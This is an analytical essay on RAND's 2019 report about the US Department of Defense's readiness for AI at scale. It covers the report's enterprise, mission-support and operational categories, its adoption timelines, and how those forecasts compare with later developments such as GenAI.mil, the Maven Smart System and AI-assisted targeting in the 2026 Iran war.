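# Danielle Tarraf's 2019 RAND report on how soon the US military could use AI at scale

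## What RAND was asked, why it warned about hype, and how it sorted military AI

In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, published a study of how ready the US military was to use artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) sorted military AI into three categories and estimated how long each would take to reach wide use in the US Department of Defense. Enterprise AI does office and management work, such as finance, personnel and health records. Mission-support AI helps people prepare or inform military operations, for example by analysing drone video. Operational AI works in combat conditions, against an adversary. The authors expected wide use of enterprise AI within five years, of most mission-support AI in five to ten years, and of most operational AI after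 more than ten.

### The request from Congress

Congress asked for the study in Section 238(e) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defence policy. The section gave the official coordinating the Pentagon's AI work one year to review advances in AI, assess how competitive the department was in the field and recommend improvements. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked RAND to carry out the study. The Pentagon had set up the JAIC that June to spread AI through the department.

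In January 2019 the RAND team met the congressional staff who had drafted the section, and the meeting narrowed the job considerably. The staff already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and their possible military uses and did not want another, though they would welcome some "myth busting". By "competitiveness" they meant whether the Pentagon was set up to build and buy AI well, regardless of what rival states were doing. The JAIC also steered the team away from studying rivals. It excluded ethics as well, because the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, was already drafting ethical principles. As a result, the report's forecast does not account for rivals' progress, which can push a military to field a weapon early, or for ethical rules, which can hold back a weapon that works.

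Danielle Tarraf, who led the 24 authors, is a control theorist by training and taught engineering at Johns Hopkins University before joining RAND. According to GovExec's biography, her defence work covered decisions under uncertainty, autonomous systems, surveillance and electronic warfare. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system, such as an aircraft, behaving as intended when outside forces disturb it. That training may have influenced the report's scheme for sorting AI, which depends on a system's surroundings, its speed and the damage an error would do, and hardly at all on the choice of algorithm.

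The team held 68 interviews in government (59 in the Pentagon, nine elsewhere) and 34 outside it (25 in industry, nine in universities). The companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, the Cleveland Clinic and Goldman Sachs, because the team wanted lessons from organisations that had tried to adopt AI widely. They added six historical case studies and a review of the Pentagon's AI spending, which RAND put in a non-public annex.

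Tarraf's team was open about the study's limits. They had about nine months, and whom they met depended partly on access and availability, especially in industry. They did not interview the intelligence agencies, which is a pity because much mission-support AI is intelligence work. They based their time estimates on judgment, drawing on the interviews, the technical literature and their own expertise, and published no model or calculation behind the dates.

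Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) added a caution about the study's independence, since Congress had not specified who should write it, the JAIC's director hired RAND, and RAND's central recommendation was to strengthen the JAIC. That is a fair reason to be wary of the advice on organisation, but a much weaker reason to doubt the forecast, which did little to help the sponsor. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*, Shanahan, the JAIC's director, had said in September 2019 that he was optimistic that 2020 would be "a breakout year" for fielding AI, whereas RAND advised patience three months later.

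### Why the authors feared hype

The excitement about AI in 2019 came from deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Engineers give a network a large set of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numbers until its answers fit the labels. In RAND's press release, which MeriTalk quoted, Tarraf acknowledged that deep learning had made "leap-ahead advances" but called its methods "brittle and artisanal". Brittle means that a system fails when its input changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a person, and artisanal means that specialists have to build it for a single task and it seldom works on another.

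Tarraf and colleagues also had an older reason for caution. The Pentagon was the main funder of AI research throughout the second half of the twentieth century, so it had paid for most of the work that disappointed. In the 1960s its research agency, now called DARPA, funded "people, not projects" and often specified no result. In 1966 a scientific committee found that machine translation had failed to improve on human translators in accuracy, speed or cost. An appendix to the report reviews this history, including two episodes that bear directly on its forecast.

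DARPA began the Speech Understanding program in 1971. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could follow 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed something far more modest: 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned on five more. (Tarraf and colleagues describe it as a $3 million program over five years, apparently a slip.)

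The research groups demonstrated their systems in 1976. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have beaten the benchmarks. But nobody had worked out at the start exactly how to test the systems, so DARPA's managers and the researchers could not agree on whether the program had succeeded, and DARPA cancelled its second five years.

The research was sound, but its timetable was unrealistic. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand, and the National Research Council credits the yearly evaluations that followed with spreading good techniques quickly. Carnegie Mellon's work from the 1970s also led, through a company founded by two of its graduates, to a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The program went on sale in 1997, about 26 years after Roberts asked for a similar machine.

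In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Program, promising computers that could "SEE, HEAR, TALK, PLAN, and REASON". Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, describes how Congress made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, so DARPA rewrote its plan. It now promised the armed services specific machines, including a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. Each needed advances in machine vision, speech or expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and those advances needed much faster computers than existed at the time. DARPA scheduled all of this over ten years. Observers at the time worried that the plan depended on "scheduled breakthroughs", because one late advance would delay everything that relied on it.

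DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the program over ten years. Software that worked in one carefully defined setting failed in the next; a vision system for steering a vehicle, for example, was no use in a factory. By 1990 the agency had dropped the original AI goals from its plans. Salisbury does not blame all of this on bad forecasting. The work on speech and language did find military and commercial users, and Congress cut defence research from the end of 1985, though the cuts cannot explain why software built for one setting failed in another.

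Tarraf and colleagues drew three lessons. The Pentagon should not repeat a history "rife with mismanaged expectations and premature hype". It should not try to force progress by setting dates for adopting immature technology. It should also stay flexible, because even experts struggle to predict which tasks will be easy or hard.

The report's case study of the 1970s "offset strategy", an effort to counter Soviet numbers with better technology, supports the second lesson. The stealth fighter and satellite navigation had passed proof-of-concept demonstrations by the mid-1970s, and both became central to American power. Assault Breaker, a plan to destroy Soviet armour with precision weapons, needed several undemonstrated technologies and cooperation between the Army and the Air Force. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, thought it could be ready "in five years", but most of it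 never arrived.

The report's own evidence includes an exception to the slow spread of military technology. After decades of cancelled drone programs, the American stock of drones grew from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 in 2011, because commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq wanted them urgently. This suggests that a technology can spread fast once it has matured and a war creates demand, but that nobody manages to plan when it will mature.

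This is why the report distinguishes demonstrations from use at scale, and its forecast depends on that distinction. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, in conditions its makers have largely chosen. Tarraf and her co-authors define use at scale as going beyond demonstrations, prototypes, pilots and isolated uses until AI is working to its full potential across the department. A program that has pleased one unit for six months is still far from that point. Reaching it requires data that different offices can share, computers and networks to run the system, trained users, and evidence that the system will behave when conditions change.

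The third lesson, that experts cannot tell which tasks will prove hard, raises doubts about the report's own estimates of how long three whole classes of task will take. Tarraf and her co-authors limited those estimates to the deep-learning advances of the preceding few years. They warned that breakthroughs are hard to predict and that later methods might not need such large training sets. Read strictly, the forecast covers how fast the Pentagon could absorb the AI of 2019 and is a much weaker guide to AI invented later.

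### Four factors and three categories

Tarraf and colleagues found that their interviewees did not agree on what AI is, and declined to define it. They used four factors to describe the conditions in which a system would have to work.

| Factor | Enterprise end of the range | Operational end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the environment | Tight, usually in the United States | Partial at best, with an adversary interfering |
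| Resources (data, computing power, communications) | Ample, or obtainable | Scarce |
| Tempo | Hours or days for an answer | Real time |
| Consequences of failure | Recoverable, with little lasting damage | Grave, including casualties |

Mission-support AI lies between the two ends. The report's main example was Project Maven, which uses computers in the United States to analyse drone video from war zones.

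An example in the report shows why the factors matter more than the task. A person in the Pentagon wants software to recognise cats in pictures from the web. Another wants software to recognise missile launchers on a battlefield, in real time, from satellite images. These look like the same problem to a user, since both involve finding an object in a picture. The authors judged that the cat system was feasible in 2019 but that the launcher system might not be.

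Identifying an enemy launcher is harder than identifying a cat. The launcher's crew has every reason to camouflage it, move it or put out a decoy. Researchers had already collected and labelled an enormous number of ordinary photographs, but labelled pictures of enemy launchers in all weathers are much harder to come by. The launcher system may also have to answer within moments over a poor link, while the cat system can take its time on a large computer with a good connection. Mislabelling a cat is harmless, but a mistake about a launcher may get people killed. A commander can therefore learn very little about battlefield performance from an impressive score on web pictures, even when the underlying algorithm is identical.

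The scheme works well here because all four factors point in the same direction. Tarraf and her coauthors called the factors independent but noted that in practice they "tend to vary in tandem", so they could combine the four scales into one, running from enterprise to operational. That single scale is less helpful when the factors point in different directions.

The RAND report places personnel records in enterprise AI. The work is done in an office, computers and data are available, and nobody needs an immediate answer. If the software miscalculates someone's pay, a clerk can correct it next month. But if it exposes the files to a foreign intelligence service, nobody can take the copies back, and an officer's debts, illnesses and family ties may remain useful to a blackmailer for decades. The setting, resources and pace still fit enterprise AI, while the consequences of failure are now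 much closer to those of operational AI, and the scheme has no rule for deciding which factor should prevail. I think it's sensible to treat the factors as measures of different things.

The environment, resources and tempo mostly determine how soon a system can work. People should demand more proof before using a system if the consequences of failure are more serious, so even a records system that is easy to build can deserve the scrutiny usually given to weapons.

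Electronic warfare, the contest to jam or deceive an enemy's radio and radar, falls in the operational category because it is fast and hostile. But Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that AI might advance more quickly there because the domain is digital. They said the same of uses where a failure would do less harm than having no capability at all.

A language model, which is a program trained on large quantities of text to produce more of it, can move between the report's categories. An office can adopt one to summarise memos, and a headquarters can later give the same model intelligence reports and ask it to suggest targets. The use has then gone from enterprise AI to something close to operational AI, although the software is the same. The categories can therefore sort the uses of a general-purpose model, but not the model itself. Good results with memos are also no evidence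 that the model will do well at targeting, where the data, the time pressure and the consequences of an error are all different. Such reuse was less of a worry in 2019, when engineers usually built a deep-learning system for one application. The report mentioned methods for transferring learning between tasks only as an area of active research.

Tarraf and her colleagues called the spectrum from enterprise to operational AI "a useful, though imperfect, simplified construct", and they drew the categories as overlapping circles with fuzzy edges. The scheme is probably good enough for a congressional reader who has to decide whether a promised delivery date is plausible, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to count how much AI of each kind the Pentagon has.

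### The dates, and the trouble with testing them

The forecast uses five-year windows, in line with the planning practices RAND found in industry. Counting from publication, the near term ended in December 2024, the middle term runs until December 2029, and the long term begins after that. RAND placed enterprise AI in the near term, most mission-support AI in the middle term and most operational AI in the long term.

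The body of the report is more guarded than its summary. In the body, Tarraf and colleagues wrote that "some" enterprise AI was ready for use at scale in the near term, and that it was "reasonably ambitious" to expect new mission-support and operational AI in the two later windows. That wording makes the later windows closer to targets than to best guesses. They also said that individual deep-learning systems might well appear sooner, because the forecast was about deployment at scale.

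These timelines also depended on adequate investment in all three categories, starting immediately. Besides buying AI systems, the Pentagon would have to pay for data and computing infrastructure, ways of testing AI, and basic research not aimed at a particular product. Tarraf and her colleagues did not say how much investment would be adequate.

An obvious objection to this forecast is that it can hardly be proved wrong. The report calls it a "rough rule of thumb" and gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it as they could a forecast that gave enterprise AI a 70 per cent chance by 2024. It also sets no numerical threshold for "at scale". If half the Pentagon's staff drafted memos with AI while its accountants still reconciled their ledgers by hand, the phrase "full potential" would not settle whether enterprise AI had arrived. Yet the report faults the Pentagon's own AI strategy for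 lacking baselines and metrics, and its history of the Speech Understanding program shows the problems that arise when nobody fixes the test in advance.

In RAND's later summary of the work, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) explained that the timelines reflected their view of "what reasonable expectations are", given the state of the technology and the four factors. They added that the Pentagon could expect faster progress in some applications, even operational ones, and should pursue it. This is a persuasive defence of the report's usefulness, because a rule of thumb gives officials a reason to ask hard questions when they hear that a battlefield system will be everywhere in three years. It doesn't do much to defend the forecast's accuracy, since a reasonable expectation can still turn out wrong.

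The forecast can still be tested, because the investment condition excuses only delay. If enterprise AI had still been rare in December 2024, a defender could have blamed Congress or the Pentagon for spending too little. Early arrival would have no such excuse unless spending had far exceeded anything RAND imagined. Operational AI in general use across the armed forces before December 2029 would clearly count against the forecast, but a handful of fielded systems would not. The forecast also implies that enterprise AI should become widespread first and operational AI last. Checking that order requires less agreement about thresholds.

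## Enterprise AI: expected within five years

Tarraf and colleagues called some enterprise AI "low-hanging fruit" for the Pentagon. The Pentagon has to pay its people, manage their careers and keep their medical records, much as a large company or a hospital group does. Companies already sold AI for this kind of work, and its relative success suggested that the Pentagon could buy it, adapt it or build something similar. Offices are also easy places to run software, judged by the report's four factors. The authors concluded that the technology for some office uses was already fairly mature, and that wide use within five years was realistic.

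The forecast's weak point is its inference from a company's success to the Pentagon's. A product that works for a bank has been shown to work only with that bank's records and staff. Tarraf and her coauthors knew this and limited the "low-hanging fruit" claim to the technical side. They called the change of culture that wide adoption would require "a monumental endeavor".

An organisation that wants to use AI everywhere has to find the tasks where it would help, decide whether to buy or build, provide the computers, train the users and keep improving the software after it is in use. Managers also need a reason to want it. Saving money may be a poor incentive in the Pentagon, according to a footnote in the report, because an office that doesn't spend its budget can lose it. Above all, the department would have to start treating its data as valuable. Many interviewees thought small steps would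 not be enough and senior leaders would have to commit to large organisational changes.

The five-year date is harder to defend than it first looks. Commercial products are a good reason to expect the technology soon, but they don't show how long three million people will take to change their habits.

### Data, talent and a centre without power

Data was the biggest problem. The Pentagon's older programs stored only what someone needed at the time, and they often kept totals but discarded the underlying records, which machine-learning systems have to train on. Storage was scarce, and slow networks made it hard to move data from sensors in the field to where it could be kept.

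Where data existed, the people who held them often refused to share. Some saw data as a source of influence or feared that sharing would invite closer oversight, while others worried that another office would suffer a security breach. Security clearances and other paperwork delayed newcomers, so people relied on acquaintances to find and obtain data. Programs built for the same kind of work often could not exchange records. Different systems sometimes gave senior officials different values for the same quantity, which made the officials less willing to trust any of the systems.

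Even stored and shared data could be unintelligible. The report's example is an Army database that lists the number of tanks at a site. The number might cover only working tanks, only those assigned to one unit, or every tank there in any condition, and the database might not explain which. Software for ordering spare parts would need that information because broken and working tanks have very different needs, and nobody could spot a misinterpretation from the number alone. Data quality and availability had been a primary barrier for both the drone-video program Project Maven and a JAIC project to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

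The Pentagon also had trouble finding AI specialists, including those it already employed. It had no job category for them, so civilians with the right skills worked under titles ranging from program analyst to operations researcher. Some interviewees treated AI, software, cybersecurity and data science as roughly the same skill. Low pay and slow hiring put the Pentagon at a disadvantage against companies, though most interviewees thought the work itself would attract people. One said they would happily take specialists who had "burned out" in industry or universities.

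The JAIC was supposed to deal with all this and had very little power to do it. Other offices had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but it could not direct their spending or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. It could keep a list of AI projects, though even that was difficult because nobody had settled what counted as one. Interviewees had different ideas of what the JAIC was for. Some wanted it to be a repository of good practice, while others wanted an agency that reported directly to the secretary of defense or the deputy.

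According to FedScoop, the JAIC began with $93 million, and the Pentagon requested $268 million for it for fiscal year 2020. Tarraf's team said they had no basis for judging the amount, but they worried about how long the funding would last, because their industry interviews suggested that spreading AI through an organisation takes a large commitment over several years.

### The verdict and how people received it

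The authors judged the Pentagon's position in AI "significantly challenged across all dimensions", which were organisation, advancement (research and testing), adoption, innovation, data and talent. They gave no scores, so the verdict does not rank the problems or provide a baseline for measuring later progress.

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer and Shanahan's superior, told MeriTalk that the report was "a thorough and thoughtful critique". He described fielding AI across the military as a "multi-generational task", which sounds much slower than RAND's forecast. A JAIC spokesman told the same outlet that the department had "not been standing still" while RAND worked. This was true to a limited extent. Breaking Defense reported that in October 2019 the deputy secretary had made the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI, but that the director could still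 offer the armed services only guidance.

Some of the press coverage was harsher than the report, or misread it. Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* concluded that it did not. Tarraf and her colleagues had said that the strategy lacked baselines and metrics, although they also found the Army and the Air Force heading in very different directions. Breaking Defense treated the $15 million as the public report's only figure on AI activity, and calculated that it was 0.002 per cent of the defence budget. The figure was the threshold for coordinating with the JAIC and did not measure total spending.

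### Start with the dull part

The report's central recommendation was to give the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) enough authority to do its job. The more ambitious option would have given it control over AI budgets and staff in the armed services. That probably required a new law, and Congress had only recently returned authority over buying equipment to the services. The report therefore offered a milder alternative: a council of service representatives under the JAIC's director, a stronger AI office in each service, and a yearly hearing before the Pentagon's top management group.

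Whichever version the Pentagon chose, the report recommended that the JAIC write a five-year road map. The JAIC's mission, which the report summarized as "scale AI and its impact", was too vague to plan around. The report proposed a narrower goal for the first five years of spreading enterprise AI across the department while building up the data, infrastructure and habits that other uses would need later. The road map would contain one-year goals, baselines and metrics. A metric is a quantity that managers track, such as the hours a clerk spends on an invoice. A baseline is its value before AI is introduced, which managers need in order to work out how much time the software saved.

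Tarraf and her colleagues admitted that this was "a less exciting objective than scaling operational AI". They preferred it because it was more likely to succeed, and because early successes would help the JAIC keep its support. It would also help prepare for military uses. That last point seems right about organisation, since an office that has learned to label and share its records has a skill that every AI project needs.

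To support the plan, RAND also recommended that the JAIC review the department's AI investments every year or two and hold workshops where technical teams could share what they had learned, including from failures. It advised the Pentagon to release selected data sets to outside researchers and make it easier for specialists to move between the military, civilian government and industry. It also recommended that every AI project's budget include money for testing, which matters most for weapons.

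### What became of the JAIC

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress placed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the deputy secretary of defense and gave its director limited power to buy AI directly, but no control over the services' budgets. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* lists the JAIC among four organisations whose staff formed the new office. The JAIC lasted about four years, although Tarraf's team had expected its role to evolve over ten years or more.

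The merger put data and AI in one office, in line with the report's diagnosis, but it did not settle who was in charge. In November 2024, a month before RAND's five-year window closed, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the office's services and governance. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (DoD OIG, 2024) found that the CDAO was overdue with both a plan for carrying out the AI strategy and a policy on AI. As a result, other offices did not clearly understand the CDAO's responsibilities, and the CDAO and the chief information officer were confused about who did what. The inspector general recommended a plan with performance measures. RAND had made almost the same criticism and recommendation in 2019.

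The Pentagon responded with a newly approved plan and promised to revise its guidance. In 2026 the DoW inspector general announced the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* to check on recommendations still open from earlier evaluations. That November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office". The office's mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

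### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, a year after the five-year window closed, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives nearly all its staff access to commercial language models on its unclassified network. The Pentagon started with Google's Gemini and promised further models to all its civilian employees, contractors and military personnel.

DefenseScoop noted at the time that the military had already been exploring and using language models for more than two years. The first experiments therefore fell within RAND's five-year window, but they seem to have reached few people. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of AI users in December 2025 at 80,000 in a workforce of 3.5 million, or a little over 2 per cent. Michael was promoting the new platform, so he benefited from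 a low starting figure, and it may leave out people who used tools built by individual services.

GenAI.mil then grew very quickly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million unique users within two months. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* found that five of the six branches had by then made it their main AI platform. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon announced the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and Fortune (2026) put the total at 1.7 million users in a workforce of three million.

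These totals count everyone who has used the platform, even if only once. But in June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which is very hard to believe. A few weeks earlier, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) had reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. A million people sending one prompt a day would have reached 57 million in under two months. The CDAO counted 1.6 million people who "have used" the platform in its first six months, and Michael's figure looks like an earlier version of that total.

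Better evidence of regular use came in September 2026, when a senior official said that GenAI.mil had drawn more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Some of them may have been trying out the new models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure that is probably more useful. Half a million is about one in six or seven of the workforce, which is a lot of people for a tool less than a year old.

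There is much less evidence that any of this improved the work. Michael's favourite example is a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours but that they can draft in five with AI's help. Congress asked for about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Even if AI saved 195 hours on each of them, the total would be 273,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. The example also leaves out the time needed to check the draft and whether Congress got a worse report.

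The CDAO claims that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks "from months to days". On the same page it credits GAMECHANGER, an older search tool for defence policy documents that it is now retiring, with cutting research from months to hours. Taken literally, these claims mean the old tool saved more time than its replacement. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Wharton business school, mentions potential productivity gains of up to 17 per cent, which nobody has measured. The inspector general's 2024 findings concerned plans and responsibilities, and came before GenAI.mil existed. If nobody recorded a baseline for how long the work took in 2024, an auditor will struggle to determine how AI has affected it since.

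Wide use of enterprise AI therefore came about a year after RAND's window closed, and there is still no proof of its benefits. Missing a five-year estimate by about a year is respectable for a rule of thumb. Michael's explanation of the delay also fits RAND's diagnosis. He said that before GenAI.mil people did not know where to find AI and "the rules were unclear". Commercial products were already available, but the organisation was slow to let people use them.

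Still, the forecast came nearly right partly because of a technology that Tarraf and her colleagues did not have in mind. They expected office AI to spread once the Pentagon had put its data in order. GenAI.mil could spread without most of that reform, because a language model can write a job description or summarise an uploaded document while the tank database stays as confusing as ever. The finance, personnel and health-record systems in the report's examples depend on the department's own data, and two million people using a chatbot is not evidence that those systems are in use.

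## Mission-support AI: expected in five to ten years

The Pentagon launched Project Maven, RAND's main example of mission-support AI, in 2017. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, American drones were collecting far more video than the available analysts could watch, and Maven's first aim was to automate that work. Tarraf and colleagues described computers in the United States searching the video and human analysts judging what the software found.

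That arrangement puts Maven between office software and weapons on all four of the report's factors. An enemy can hide from the drone but cannot easily interfere with a computer in the United States. The computer has plenty of power and a good connection, although labelled pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. Analysts may need an answer within minutes or hours but rarely within a second. Missing a vehicle can lead to deaths, but a mistaken alert does no harm if an analyst catches it.

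Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017, after only six months of development. A week into combat trials, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

Maven was already closer to combat than RAND's description suggests. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that in December 2017 the military took Maven to an airbase in Somalia that American special forces were using. In October 2019, about two months before RAND published, special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off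 the arm of a third, who later said that they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected his claim. This still counts as mission support because a person made the decision, although it had the speed and consequences of combat.

### Three technical reasons for delay

Tarraf and her colleagues thought analysing drone video was a natural use for deep learning because it had become so good at recognising objects in photographs. But they expected most mission-support AI to take five to ten years, for three technical reasons.

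The first was brittleness. Tarraf's team cited the number and variety of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network give the wrong answer. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. A network classifies a picture by combining the values of many pixels, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a different answer. The network might then classify a launcher as a bus, though a person would still see a launcher. An enemy has an obvious interest in finding such changes, and the team wanted designers to plan for them from the start.

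The second reason was that companies had tuned the technology for commercial goals. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told Congress in December 2018 that commercial search prioritizes precision over recall. Precision is the share of flagged objects that the software identifies correctly. Recall is the share of the objects being sought that the software finds. The report's example was a search for missile launchers in satellite images. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the images contain 100 launchers and the Pentagon can choose between two systems.

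| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 60 | 400 |
| Launchers found | 57 | 95 |
| Launchers missed | 43 | 5 |
| False alarms | 3 | 305 |
| Precision | 95% | 24% |
| Recall | 57% | 95% |

System B finds 38 more launchers than System A but raises 302 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra launcher. If an analyst needs a minute to dismiss a false alarm, that is about five hours of extra work. An analyst may accept this because any of the 38 launchers could fire on American troops. A search company would choose System A, because its customers usually need only a few good results and would soon leave if three in four were wrong.

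The case for B depends entirely on the analyst having those five hours, because without them B would put 305 wrong objects on a target list.

Commercial systems also depended on resources that a military unit might not have. Engineers have to retrain an image classifier as its data change. Companies usually did this on large remote computers, but a headquarters in a war zone may lose its connection to them.

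The third reason was that deep learning was "artisanal". A program that finds trucks in desert video might need new labelled examples and a good deal of engineering before it could find boats in satellite images.

### How the reasons have aged

The artisanal argument has held up worst. A developer now trains a general-purpose model once, on a broad mixture of data, and customers adapt it to many tasks, often just by writing instructions. One of these models, Anthropic's Claude, was not handcrafted for the Maven Smart System, but the Pentagon has put it into that platform, according to Bloomberg (2026). The platform, made by the software company Palantir, brings many sources of military data together on one screen.

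Tarraf and colleagues allowed that learning might one day transfer between tasks and that training sets might shrink. Learning now does transfer, but they were only half right about training sets. General-purpose models train on more data than the systems of 2019 did, though the customer no longer has to supply most of it.

The change is smaller for image recognition. Shabibi reports that Maven's developers trained its early vision models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. A language model that summarises intelligence reports doesn't replace that work.

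The commercial-goals argument was partly about a problem that is easy to fix. An image classifier normally gives each object a score, and its operator sets the minimum score that triggers an alert. Lowering that threshold moves a system from A towards B in the table, though it will not help detect a launcher that the network scores close to zero.

The shortage of suitable computers has lasted much longer. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, calling computing power "one of our biggest challenges". Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. He wanted secure, government-owned data centres and portable computers for troops in the field. RAND had raised nearly the same problem seven years earlier.

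Companies that sell AI to the military may also set conditions on its use, a difficulty the RAND report did not discuss. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and gave the armed forces 180 days to remove its products, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. American forces were using Claude against Iran at the time.

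Brittleness is the reason that has held up best. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys all hinder Maven. Its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Airwars does not date that figure or explain whether "accuracy" means precision, recall or something else, so it is a poor guide to how Maven performs today. But a drop of that size with a change of terrain is what the RAND report meant by brittle, and an enemy can put out decoys cheaply.

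Language models can fail in a different way, by producing a fluent answer with no basis in fact. In Science Friday's *How Is AI Being Used In The Iran War?* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao argued that they still do this when a military headquarters uses them. That is probably right, but Hao was reasoning from ordinary experience with chatbots. We can't infer from that how often Claude misread intelligence reports in 2026, which is the number that would settle the matter.

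### How far the Maven Smart System has spread

RAND's window for mission-support AI runs until December 2029. By March 2026 the American military was using the Maven Smart System in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as space. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September.

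The expansion continued through the autumn. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. The platform combines object detection from drone video with satellite images, troop records and supply status. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on its contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Harper (2026) reported in November, in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, that the Coast Guard was also pursuing the system.

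The platform's formal status is more confusing, because the Pentagon has used the name Maven for two programs. According to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), Project Maven moved in 2023 to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, and became a "program of record". That is the Pentagon's term for an established program with its own place in the budget. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record too, by the end of September. DefenseScoop reports that in the same memo he ordered the system's administration to be moved from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

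This fits the RAND forecast well for intelligence and targeting. A platform that every combatant command uses, with 100,000 users, is well beyond a demonstration or a pilot. Mazol attributed the growth to the war with Iran. Drones likewise spread quickly once commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted them.

Logistics planning, another of the report's examples of mission-support AI, seems to be further behind. In early September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the Maven Smart System was supporting logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Later that month he told a conference that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains and logistics to its other data. RAND had found much the same data problem in 2019. The Pentagon has three more years to solve it if the forecast for most mission-support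 AI is to hold.

The user numbers also give a reason to doubt that AI spread in the order RAND expected. If Mazol's figure and Emil Michael's count of 80,000 AI users in December 2025 were both right, Maven alone had more than half that many users a month later. That would mean mission-support AI was spreading alongside office AI, and possibly ahead of it.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called this "using AI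 at scale".

The military says it uses AI to sort information and leaves decisions to people. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. But he also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

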